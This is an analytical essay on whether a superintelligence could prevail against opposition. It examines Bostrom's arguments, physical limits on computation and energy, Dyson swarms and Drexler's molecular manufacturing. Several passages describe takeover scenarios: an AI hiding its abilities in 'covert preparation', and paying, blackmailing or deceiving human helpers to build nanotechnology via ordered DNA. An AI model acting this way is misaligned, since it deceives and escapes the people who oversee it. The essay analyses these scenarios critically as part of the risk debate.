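# Could a Superintelligence Get What It Wants? Technological Maturity and the Limits of Power

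## What does it mean to say a superintelligence would get what it wants?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system whose cognitive abilities far exceed those of humans in nearly every field. Many writers on AI risk hold that such a system could develop technology well beyond today's and use it to reach its goals even if the rest of the world tried to stop it. The best-known statement of this claim is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and much of the later debate uses his vocabulary. The claim combines several assertions about physics, engineering and conflict, and a person can accept some and reject others.

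A superintelligence gets what it wants, in the sense used here, if the outcome it steers toward comes about despite other agents' efforts to prevent it. *The Problem*, an essay by MIRI, a research institute that urges governments to halt the development of superintelligence, uses "goal-oriented behavior" to mean persistently changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. This doesn't require human-like desires or emotions. The essay's example is the chess program Stockfish, which steers toward a win throughout the game and revises its plan when the opponent blocks it.

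### The vocabulary

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. The definition doesn't specify which humans, or how many. A system might outdo any single scientist and still lose to a well-run institute with five thousand staff. This omission is serious for questions of power because a superintelligence's opponents would be institutions.

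*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a stricter standard. It compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably beat such groups in virtually all fields and finish perhaps ten times sooner, in about a year. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because, with unlimited tools, they could first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no system could ever beat them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, fail the test because each excels in only one domain. A single superintelligence may, however, consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

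This definition measures success at solving problems and leaves out money, machinery and soldiers. Other definitions are less careful. MIRI describes superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". If military capacity means skill at planning a campaign, this is close to DeepMind's definition. If it means the force a system can actually use, a superintelligence would win by definition.

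Technological maturity is Bostrom's term for a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. A mature civilisation could, for instance, send probes to other stars, where they would copy themselves using local material. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that continued research would eventually yield every important basic capability that technology can give, but adds that obtaining a capability does not determine whether or how anyone will use it.

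The remaining two terms concern other people. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary written for an online reading group on the book, describes a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. Either can exist without the other. The United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or had one within reach, while it alone possessed nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, but it did not form a singleton. A world government that states created by treaty would be a singleton formed without conquest.

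### Intelligence, power over nature and power over agents

Arguments about superintelligence often conflate three properties. Intelligence, as Bostrom uses the word, is skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. Technological capability is what an agent can do with matter and energy. Power over other agents is the ability to prevail when they want something different, and it depends on what they can do.

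Bostrom separates the last two in his chapter on "cognitive superpowers". If an agent has no opponents, its starting level of intelligence and technology hardly matters once it clears a certain minimum, because it can plot a safe course toward whatever capabilities it lacks. He calls this minimum the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. Above it, a patient, unified agent that takes care to avoid catastrophe could go on to colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. The threshold is very low. Present-day humanity is above it, and Bostrom suggests that humans with stone axes and bone tools may have been above it twenty thousand years ago. On his account, humanity lacks unity and patience. An agent therefore doesn't need to be superintelligent to gain enormous power over nature in the long run.

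When an agent has opponents, the absolute level of its abilities matters less than the gap between its abilities and everyone else's. Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter in a struggle for control: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation, so at most one agent can hold each superpower at a time. He also says a full-blown superintelligence would have all six. Both statements can hold only while the system has no peer, since two equally matched superintelligences could each easily pass DeepMind's test without having any superpowers.

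The link between intelligence and power over nature is also weaker than it seems. Bostrom argues from the human case that slightly expanded mental faculties let people accumulate knowledge across generations, which eventually led to space flight and hydrogen bombs. *Superintelligence 8*, the following week's post in the reading group, quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that a much larger growth in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

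Davis is right that one species is a poor basis for a general law, but his objection does not show that intelligence matters little. If the human advantage came mainly from storing and passing on knowledge, digital systems seem well placed to gain a similar advantage, since Genewein and colleagues note that they can copy their memories without loss and share what they learn at high bandwidth. But it took thousands of years, and a great many people and tools, to turn human knowledge into hydrogen bombs. We would need evidence beyond the comparison with mice to know how much of that time a better mind could save.

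### The argument in five steps

With the terms apart, the argument that a superintelligence could get what it wants comes down to five claims.

1. Physics allows technology far beyond ours. This would be false if present technology already stood near the physical limits in the areas that matter for power, such as energy, computing and weapons. Limits certainly exist. Genewein and colleagues, who write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", list the speed of light and the minimum energy cost of erasing information among them. They also concede that such general limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

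2. A superintelligence could develop and build that technology fast enough. This fails if thinking is not the slow part. Experiments on living organisms or whole economies run in real time wherever simulation is too imprecise to replace them, and construction takes time, energy and materials however good the blueprint. Some technologies may be consistent with physical law and yet so hard to develop that no amount of effort reaches them. "Fast enough" also depends on the opposition: ten years would be quick for building a new industry and hopelessly slow for a system whose owners could cut its power this afternoon.

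3. Its intelligence would make up for starting with few resources. The claim is false if laboratories, capital and energy contribute things for which no amount of cleverness can substitute. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to the post by Grace, argues that a small group with a technological lead normally still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. By his estimate a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he calls conceivable but unlikely. A commenter replied that such a team need only outmatch the world's armies, a far smaller target than its economy. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than those armies. He agrees with Bostrom, however, that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage,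 above all if it took the world by surprise. So they differ mainly over how likely the jump is.

4. It could then overcome human and artificial opponents. This would be false if states could inflict intolerable damage across any technological gap, or if other AI systems of similar ability stood in the way. It could also fail for want of a contender. Grace observes that all the running copies of an AI program might together outweigh the rest of humanity in economic value and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different owners would direct them to different ends. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. Bostrom himself limits his conclusion to a superintelligence that faces no intellectual peers and no effective safety measures that humans arranged in advance.

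5. It could keep control and use it for its aims. Victory might destroy what the aims require, or control might decay with time and distance, though an aim confined to one island asks far less than an aim that spans galaxies. Internal division is another way to fail. Human conspirators who seize power have to fear one another, and Bostrom argues that an AI forming a single unified agent would escape this problem. For a superintelligence made of millions of copies, that unity is itself an assumption in need of support.

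The argument needs all five claims to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 percent. But refuting one claim would not refute the conclusion, because there are other routes to it. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence could hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets or break into existing weapons systems. These routes require no new physics or engineering, so they would remain open even if the first two claims were false. He thinks they may be slower than building new infrastructure, and they depend more on defeating human opponents by skill alone.

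The argument is also conditional, since it concerns what a superintelligence could do if one existed. Bostrom ends the chapter by reminding readers that "could" is different from "would". In his view, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so we can infer little about a system's final goals from its ability. He also doesn't claim that superintelligence is close. A reader can consistently accept or reject all five claims regardless of when they expect superintelligence to arrive or whether they expect it to be benevolent.

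### With mature technology, or from inside a data centre

How hard the five claims are to defend depends on what the system starts with. Bostrom says that a superintelligence in control of a nanotech assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds products molecule by molecule, could already overcome any natural obstacle to its survival. A stronger assumption is that the system has every mature technology from the outset. This settles the questions about physics, speed and starting resources, and leaves only whether opponents with present-day equipment could resist the system and whether it could keep what it won. The conclusion is then much easier to reach, so an argument that assumes mature technology without saying so can seem stronger than it is.

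Most of the dispute concerns a different system, software running on computers that other people own, power and can switch off. Bostrom thinks even this would be enough. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," he writes, and it could start with an ordinary screen that lets it send information to one human accomplice. He gives a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. The system works out how to design proteins that fold into useful parts, then emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order. A person it has paid, blackmailed or fooled receives the vials and mixes them. The proteins assemble into a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds better ones until the system has advanced nanotechnology.

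Bostrom warns against fixing on the details, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan. He argues that any concrete scenario therefore gives only a lower bound on what it could do. But a scenario sets a lower bound only if it would itself work. Emailing a laboratory and finding a gullible helper are uncontroversial steps, since, as he says, they take no more than human intelligence. AI has also made progress on the protein problem since 2014, though predicting a protein's shape, as AlphaFold does, is some way from designing parts for a working machine. The scenario depends most on its last stage, where crude machines build better ones, yet it includes almost nothing about how many failed attempts or months of laboratory work it would take to get from the beaker to a general-purpose factory.

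The system in the data centre also has to gain influence over people before it has much power over nature, whereas with mature technology it could use its power over nature to gain power over people. It must get people to act for it, by payment, persuasion or deceit, while they can still shut it down. Bostrom's takeover scenario includes such a phase of "covert preparation", in which the system hides its abilities until it no longer needs secrecy. How long it would have to hide them depends on how much it still has to invent and build.

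## How far is present technology from the physical limits?

Today's chips use millions of times more energy per operation than thermodynamics requires to erase a bit, and humanity uses about one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output. Gaps this large are the best evidence for the first of the five claims, that physics allows technology far beyond ours. Showing that anyone could build such technology requires a further argument.

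### Does everything possible come to exist?

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that continued research would eventually yield every important basic capability that physical law and material constraints allow. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as reaching orbit cheaply, so the failure of one line of research does not refute it if another leads to the same ability. Bostrom also expects general progress in instruments and understanding to make neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort succeeds. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short encyclopedia entry, extends the claim to all capabilities that physics allows. That version is easier to refute, since one trivial capability that nobody ever developed would be a counterexample.

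Bostrom describes two ways his version of the conjecture could be false. A possible technology might be too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop it even though they could have and research continues in other fields. The first possibility is the bigger concern in the case of a superintelligence, which would be unlikely to overlook a technology it had a strong use for. The conjecture also sets no deadline, so it would still be true if the last important capability took a million years to arrive.

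The physicist David Deutsch defends a broader principle. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that any transformation of matter, important or not, is achievable with the right knowledge unless the laws of nature forbid it. He reasons that if some transformation stayed out of reach whatever anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature. Since he holds that regularities in nature have explanations in terms of laws, he concludes that a law would forbid the transformation after all. The principle doesn't imply that anyone will ever acquire the necessary knowledge, which is what matters for a forecast. For example, someone can know that a safe has a combination without knowing how long it will take to find.

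### What calculation can establish

Bostrom uses theoretical applied science, which the engineer Eric Drexler named, to find out which technologies are possible before anyone can build them. Its practitioners work out from established physical law, often with computer simulations, how a machine would behave if it were built. In 1903, 54 years before Sputnik, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for space travel when he calculated that a liquid-fuelled rocket could reach orbital speed.

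The method works best on simple designs with wide safety margins, because the designer can then tolerate errors in the calculation. A sound positive result shows that something at least this good is possible, but not when or how people could build it. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) use the same approach, which they call "exploratory engineering", to study the colonisation of other galaxies. They admit that it is much easier to show that a technique is compatible with known physics than to show that people could plausibly develop it. To argue that people could, they assume that, in the long run, humans can reproduce anything that occurs in nature and automate any task they can perform. History gives both assumptions some support, but neither follows from physics.

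Calculation can also go wrong more simply, when the person doing it leaves out a relevant law. And it is of little use when a system's behaviour depends on facts nobody has measured, which is normal in biology.

### The energy cost of thinking

The calculations are firmest for computation. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that there is a minimum because the laws of motion never destroy information, so an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it ends up in the random movement of molecules, entropy rises and the computer gives off heat. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

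*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma 2026), a single-author preprint, compiles figures for current hardware. At its advertised peak, Nvidia's 2026 accelerator performs about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule on four-bit numbers. Each operation uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, the energy of roughly 14 million ideal bit erasures. For real workloads, including memory access and cooling, Sharma assumes 10¹² operations per joule, a twenty-fifth of the advertised peak.

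The figure of 14 million overstates the gap, as Sharma warns, because one arithmetical operation involves many bit operations. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that even a very efficient chip must switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each four-bit operation. If every switch erased one bit, the true gap at peak would be a factor of between about 5,000 and 500,000.

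Ho and colleagues also estimate how much of that gap ordinary silicon technology (CMOS) could close. A transistor has to hold its state reliably against thermal noise, which takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, and the chip has to charge the wires that connect its transistors. Their central estimate for the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips, though the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. They cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for energy efficiency. If that pace continued, chips would reach the ceiling in roughly twenty years.

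| | Joules per operation | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 K | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Ceiling for silicon chips (Ho and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 70,000 |
| Human brain (Sharma) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 70,000 to 7 million |
| 2026 chip, advertised peak | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 14 million |
| 2026 chip, real workloads | 10⁻¹² | 350 million |

Others put the limit much closer. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a flattening trend in efficiency and a minimum for silicon of around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. At its advertised peak, the 2026 chip already uses less than that, partly because four-bit arithmetic takes so little energy, so the minimum can't apply to all silicon computation. But the flattening is real. By Sharma's figures, the newest accelerator is no more efficient per chip than its predecessor,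 because its power draw rose along with its speed.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that matter at body temperature can support human thought on that little power. Estimates of how much computing it does range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, depending on which events in a neuron one counts. On these figures, the brain uses 50 to 5,000 times less energy per operation than AI hardware does in real workloads, though its advantage could be as small as a factor of two over hardware running at its advertised peak. The brain's efficiency doesn't show how close a machine could come to Landauer's bound, because the brain's energy use per operation is at least tens of thousands of times above that bound.

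Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could carry out any computation in reversible steps, which in principle need not give off heat. In practice, errors occur, and correcting them means erasing bits. Markov (2014) reports in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that superconducting circuits had run below the Landauer threshold at four degrees above absolute zero, but nobody had managed to scale them up. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits at the Landauer scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

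### Limits too distant to matter

Three further limits come from quantum mechanics and gravity. Hans Bremermann proposed in the 1960s that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. This is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd derives his own limit from a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which says that a system with average energy E needs at least h/(4E) seconds to move between two fully distinguishable states. A one-kilogram computer that could use all its mass as energy for computing could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure.

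Lloyd calls this machine the "ultimate laptop" and gives it a volume of one litre. Its memory would hold about 10³¹ bits. It would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, and removing its errors alone would require an energy throughput of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd says that "packaging issues alone" make it unlikely that the memory limit can be reached.

Physicist Jacob Bekenstein's bound is even looser, and only a black hole reaches it. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits of information, where ħ is h divided by 2π. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, that is about 10⁴² bits, a hundred billion times the memory of Lloyd's laptop.

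In Lloyd's more conservative case, a kilogram of ordinary matter stores a bit on each atomic nucleus and could perform around 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, however, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, over a million times the power that all of humanity uses. Heat would therefore constrain the design long before the quantum limit on speed did, so the computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible.

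Real chips run into obstacles even sooner, and most of them concern moving information around. Ho and colleagues give typical energy figures of about 150 femtojoules for an operation on 16-bit numbers and about 5,000 femtojoules to fetch a single bit from main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes some 500 times as much energy as using it. Markov adds that wires slow down relative to transistors as both shrink, that insulating layers are only a few atoms thick, and that chips produce so much heat that part of the circuitry must stay switched off at any moment. He reaches these conclusions without calculating anything from the speed of light or Planck's constant. By his account, limits like Lloyd's would let the historical growth in computing continue for 150 or even 600 years, while the industry's own engineers in 2014 expected it to last another 10 to 20.

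Engineering limits can sometimes be overcome. A textbook formula for diffraction implies that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres can't print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers reached 14 nanometres with the same light by distorting the masks to compensate for the blur. But Markov also gives examples of progress falling short, such as a forecast of 10-gigahertz processors for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, suggests that the physical limits on intelligence may be too far off to matter in practice. He is right about Bremermann, Bekenstein and the ultimate laptop, but progress toward those limits won't necessarily be easy.

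### The Sun as a power supply

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, 19 trillion times as much. To collect a large share of this, a civilisation would need a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. Physical law leaves little doubt that the collectors would work. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), a complete sphere at the Earth's distance could in theory turn about 95 percent of the light into useful work, though efficiencies in the tens of percent are more likely because each further gain takes far more material.

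Armstrong and Sandberg describe how to build a Dyson swarm. Machines would take the planet Mercury apart and turn half its mass into reflectors at roughly Mercury's distance from the Sun, enough for a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of that energy goes into launching material into space, and that turning the material into working collectors takes five years. Each square kilometre of collector would then provide the energy for nearly 700 more within five years, and Mercury would be gone after about six rounds. They estimate that the whole process would take 31 years, with most of the planet taken apart in the last four.

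*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) recommends Mars as the production site because its surface is less harsh and it is easier to reach, although collectors at that distance from the Sun must be much larger. Waste heat is a more serious problem than the choice of planet. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman considers the end of the plan, when most of the Sun's output would be flowing to Mercury. If all of that energy turned to heat there, the planet's surface would have to reach 97,000 degrees to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 degrees, and Mercury's own rock and iron melt at around 2,000.

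So the exponential growth has to stop after about two decades. If the surface stays at 4,000 degrees and half the delivered energy goes into lifting material, dismantling Mercury takes about 50 years. At 2,000 degrees it takes about 850. These figures are generous, because Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting. If all the rest became heat on the planet, both times would be nine times longer.

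This rules out the 31-year schedule but not the swarm itself. The reflectors could be far thinner. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) puts the lower limit at around 0.8 grams per square metre, below which sunlight would blow the structure away, and the iron layer weighs almost 5,000 times that. At the minimum weight, the whole swarm would need only one or two percent of the mass of the asteroid belt, though real collectors would weigh more than bare foil. Asteroids also shed heat more easily than a planet because they are small and scattered. Even if growth ended when Mercury's surface reached 2,000 degrees, the planet would by then be receiving millions of times more power than humanity uses now.

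The limit on energy use is much lower on Earth. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If power from reactors or from space added one percent to that heat, about 60 times what people use now, the average temperature would rise by more than half a degree before any feedbacks. A superintelligence that still needed the Earth's surface in its present state would reach this limit long before it ran short of fuel.

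Explosives have less room to improve. Fusing deuterium with tritium, as hydrogen bombs do, converts about 0.4 percent of the fuel's mass into energy. Perfect conversion would yield about 270 times as much energy per kilogram. Real bombs release less energy than their fuel allows, so the remaining margin is larger, but it is still tiny next to the margins in computing and solar power. Any overwhelming military advantage from mature technology would therefore have to come mostly from something other than bigger explosions.

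### What supports each mature technology

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom lists capabilities he expects a technologically mature civilisation to have. Nature already contains working examples of some, while others are supported only by calculations. Several depend on facts that nobody yet knows.

| Capability | Support | What could still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Machines able to do all human work | Nature: humans do it on 20 watts of brain power | Finding a workable design |
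| Machines that copy themselves from raw materials | Nature: bacteria, plants | Harsh places, such as asteroids |
| Redesigned organisms | Nature: evolution has produced millions of designs | Predicting the effect of changes |
| Molecular manufacturing of a wide range of products | Calculation: cells make only certain products | A path from present tools |
| Dyson swarms | Calculation | Heat, upkeep, coordination |
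| Probes at half the speed of light or more | Calculation | Dust, braking |
| Computers that run vast numbers of fast superintelligences | Calculation | Heat, wiring, how much computation a mind needs |
| Reversal of ageing in humans | Unknown | How many kinds of damage there are, and how they interact |
| Uploading a brain into a computer | Unknown | How much detail the copy needs |
| Revival of people frozen after death | Unknown | Whether freezing preserved the person |

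A natural example is a stronger existence proof the more closely it matches the proposed machine. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. The acorn shows that a one-gram object can do this in soil and rain. An asteroid has neither, so a machine that worked there would need abilities no acorn has.

Ageing shows how hard it can be to judge from an example in nature what technology could achieve. The hydra, a small freshwater animal, shows no measurable rise in its death rate as it gets older, so no law of nature makes ageing universal. But a hydra constantly replaces nearly all its cells, and an adult human who replaced their neurons this way might lose the memories that made survival worth having. Whether doctors could repair an old human body without such losses depends on details of human biology that cannot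 be inferred from thermodynamics or the hydra.

The uncertainty about uploading is similar. Armstrong and Sandberg consider 100 terabytes a reasonable estimate of the data needed to describe a brain's connections, which is easy to store today. If a map of those connections were enough, the main task would be scanning them. If a faithful copy also required the chemical state of each synapse, the scan would have to capture far more data, perhaps from tissue that the instrument alters on contact. Bostrom's list also includes conscious digital minds, and no existing measurement could establish whether a given copy was conscious.

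Whether a frozen person's memories could ever be recovered depends on whether the tissue still holds the information that made them up, which is already settled. If that information has dispersed beyond recovery, even a technologically mature civilisation could not restore it.

### From "not forbidden" to "buildable"

When people say that physics doesn't forbid a machine, they usually mean that they have checked it against the laws they thought relevant, not against a complete list. The Mercury plan satisfied conservation of energy and its gravitational arithmetic was sound, but it conflicted with the law of thermal radiation, known since the nineteenth century. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but humans who reason about what it could build will keep making them. Their errors will tend to overstate what it could build, because overlooking a law can only make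 a design look easier.

Even a design that passes every check may be impossible to build. Genewein and colleagues list "physical non-universality" among the limits on a superintelligence, which means that nothing can produce some logically possible arrangements of matter with finite space and energy. In a milder and more common version of the problem, an object may be stable once it exists, but every known way of assembling it requires tools as advanced as the object itself. Life shows that systems with this kind of circular dependence can sometimes start from almost nothing, though it took hundreds of millions of years and the resources of a planet.

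Technical difficulty often only delays a technology. Markov mentions a 2004 roadmap that forecast quantum computers with 50 physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, by 2012. They arrived about five years late. Cases like this support Bostrom's conjecture, but they all involve technologies that people eventually built. Technologies that remain unbuilt have no arrival date to compare with the forecast, so the historical record makes it look safer than it is to infer that a physically possible technology can be built.

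Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is the clearest example of how much depends on the inference. It requires a machine that can copy itself on arrival in another galaxy. The heaviest design they cite, a detailed one from 1980, weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to reproduce. The lightest is a molecular assembler of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, but they write that no current engineering pathway leads to it. They settle on 30 grams, mainly by analogy with seeds. At that mass, and with fusion rockets, a swarm of solar collectors that captured a third of the Sun's light could launch the whole fleet with six hours of its output. If the best machine anyone can build weighs 500 tonnes, the same launch would take 11,400 years of output.

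## Could machines build things atom by atom?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products by using programmable molecular machines to guide individual molecules into place. The lightest machine in Armstrong and Sandberg's range, an assembler of about four femtograms, would work this way. Much of the argument about what a superintelligence could do rests on this idea. A system that starts inside a data centre depends on mines, refineries, chip plants and the people who run them. If the system had one machine that could turn cheap chemicals into almost any product, including copies of itself, it could do without most of them, and its opponents could no longer stop it by closing a factory or refusing a delivery.

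Larger machines could copy themselves too, but the 500-tonne design would take centuries. Molecular machines attract so much attention because, in theory, they could do it in hours, starting from something that fits in a test tube.

### How the proposed factory would work

Eric Drexler popularised the idea of building things atom by atom in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, reactive molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas, and the chemist picks conditions under which most collisions give the right product. Drexler would instead fix a reactive molecule to the tip of a tool and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, a method he calls mechanosynthesis. The molecule would react at that spot because it would touch nothing else it could react with. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reports that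 Drexler considers the phrase "atom by atom" technically inaccurate, since his tools would carry small molecules. He also disavows the idea of a "universal assembler" that could make every possible object.

At room temperature, thermal motion shakes the tool. If the structure holding the tip behaves like a spring of stiffness s, the tip's typical displacement in any one direction is √(kT/s), where kT is the same thermal energy as in Landauer's principle. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. *Nanosystems* calls for placing molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres. The tip would stray further than that about once in a million placements, and doubling the stiffness would cut this to less than one in a hundred billion. At a hundredth of the original stiffness, the tip would miss more often than not.

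Drexler therefore wants machines made of diamond or something similarly rigid. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list rigidity and reduced thermal vibration among the advantages of such "diamondoid" materials over biological ones. But the whole chain from tool to workpiece has to be stiff, so a rigid arm helps little if the object being built wobbles.

In the full factory, the smallest devices would join molecules into small parts. Conveyors would carry these to larger devices, which would join them into larger parts, and so on until the products were big enough to hold. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine, possibly small enough to fit on a desktop, that takes in natural gas, propane or acetylene and needs electricity and cooling.

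Drexler argues that atom-by-atom manufacturing would be fast because its machines would be so small. An arm a millionth as long has a millionth as far to move, so at the same speed it completes a million times as many cycles per second. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the resulting claims. Each device would perform more than a million operations per second. A factory would produce a kilogram of goods in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, and could double its own capital stock in the same time. At that rate, one gram of factory would grow to a million tonnes in under five days, provided feedstock, energy and cooling kept up.

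The kilogram claim follows from the speed of a single device. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, each placing a million atoms per second, could place them all in 10,000 seconds. The assembler arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, so that many arms would together weigh less than half a gram. Even if conveyors, computers and casing weighed a thousand times as much, the factory would fit on a desk. The hard part is building one arm that makes the right bond a million times a second, almost without error, which nobody has done. Rintamaki, who planned experiments of his own, thinks the book's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real devices turn out slower and weaker than it suggests.

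### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such assemblers were physically impossible. A reaction involves many atoms at once, so he thought an assembler would need a separate finger to control each one. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger couldn't be released on command.

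The two men debated this in four letters published in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, bring molecules together without gripping every atom, because the atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley accepted the comparison but argued that it limited what an assembler could make. He wrote that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or titanium. Drexler replied that his factory would contain no enzymes and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond from vapours and solutions.

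In his last letter, Smalley denied that pushing two molecules together gives enough control. He agreed that they would react, but said the reaction would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley was wrong about the fingers, because Drexler hadn't proposed them and experimenters had already moved single atoms. IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1990, and in 2003 a Japanese group used a mechanical probe to pick up single silicon atoms and put them down again. Few chemists seem to have shared Smalley's view of water. Drexler complained in a 2004 letter that no scientist had been willing to endorse it (reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, 2004). But Smalley's point about the short list was a good one,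 because a nanofactory needs a broad set of reactions that each work nearly every time. Calculations can suggest candidates, but only experiments can confirm them.

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), an official American review, came to much the same view. It acknowledged that Drexler's arguments use accepted science and compared them to Tsiolkovsky's early work on rockets. But it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such systems could carry out, or their error rates, speed and efficiency. It added that proving a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it", especially when the tools for building it don't exist either. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

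The review also explained why even a low error rate matters in large products. If one join in 10,000 goes wrong, a product with 1,000 joins comes out perfect nine times in ten, but a product with 100,000 joins comes out perfect about once in 20,000 attempts. Simple self-assembly, in which parts drift about until they fit together, cannot correct such mistakes. Factories and cells avoid the problem by removing faulty parts before the next stage.

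### What living cells prove

A ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in every cell, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order they specify, so new instructions give a new protein. A bacterium contains thousands of ribosomes along with everything it needs to make more, and in a rich broth it copies itself in about 20 minutes. Cells also have moving machinery. Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* describes a rotor, powered by a flow of hydrogen ions, that spins a bacterium's tail at several hundred revolutions per second.

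The claim that a factory could double within three hours is among the better supported ones, even though it sounds the most fantastic, because bacteria already double faster than that. Cells also show that molecular machines can follow a program and work reliably despite thermal motion.

Living cells give much less support to the rest of *Nanosystems*. A bacterial ribosome adds around 20 amino acids per second, tens of thousands of times slower than Drexler's proposed devices, and gets roughly one in several thousand wrong. Cells can tolerate these errors because most proteins still work with one wrong amino acid, and cells break down and replace those that don't. A rigid bearing may be less likely to work with an atom out of place. Cells also make mostly soft materials, apart from a few minerals such as those in bone and shell.

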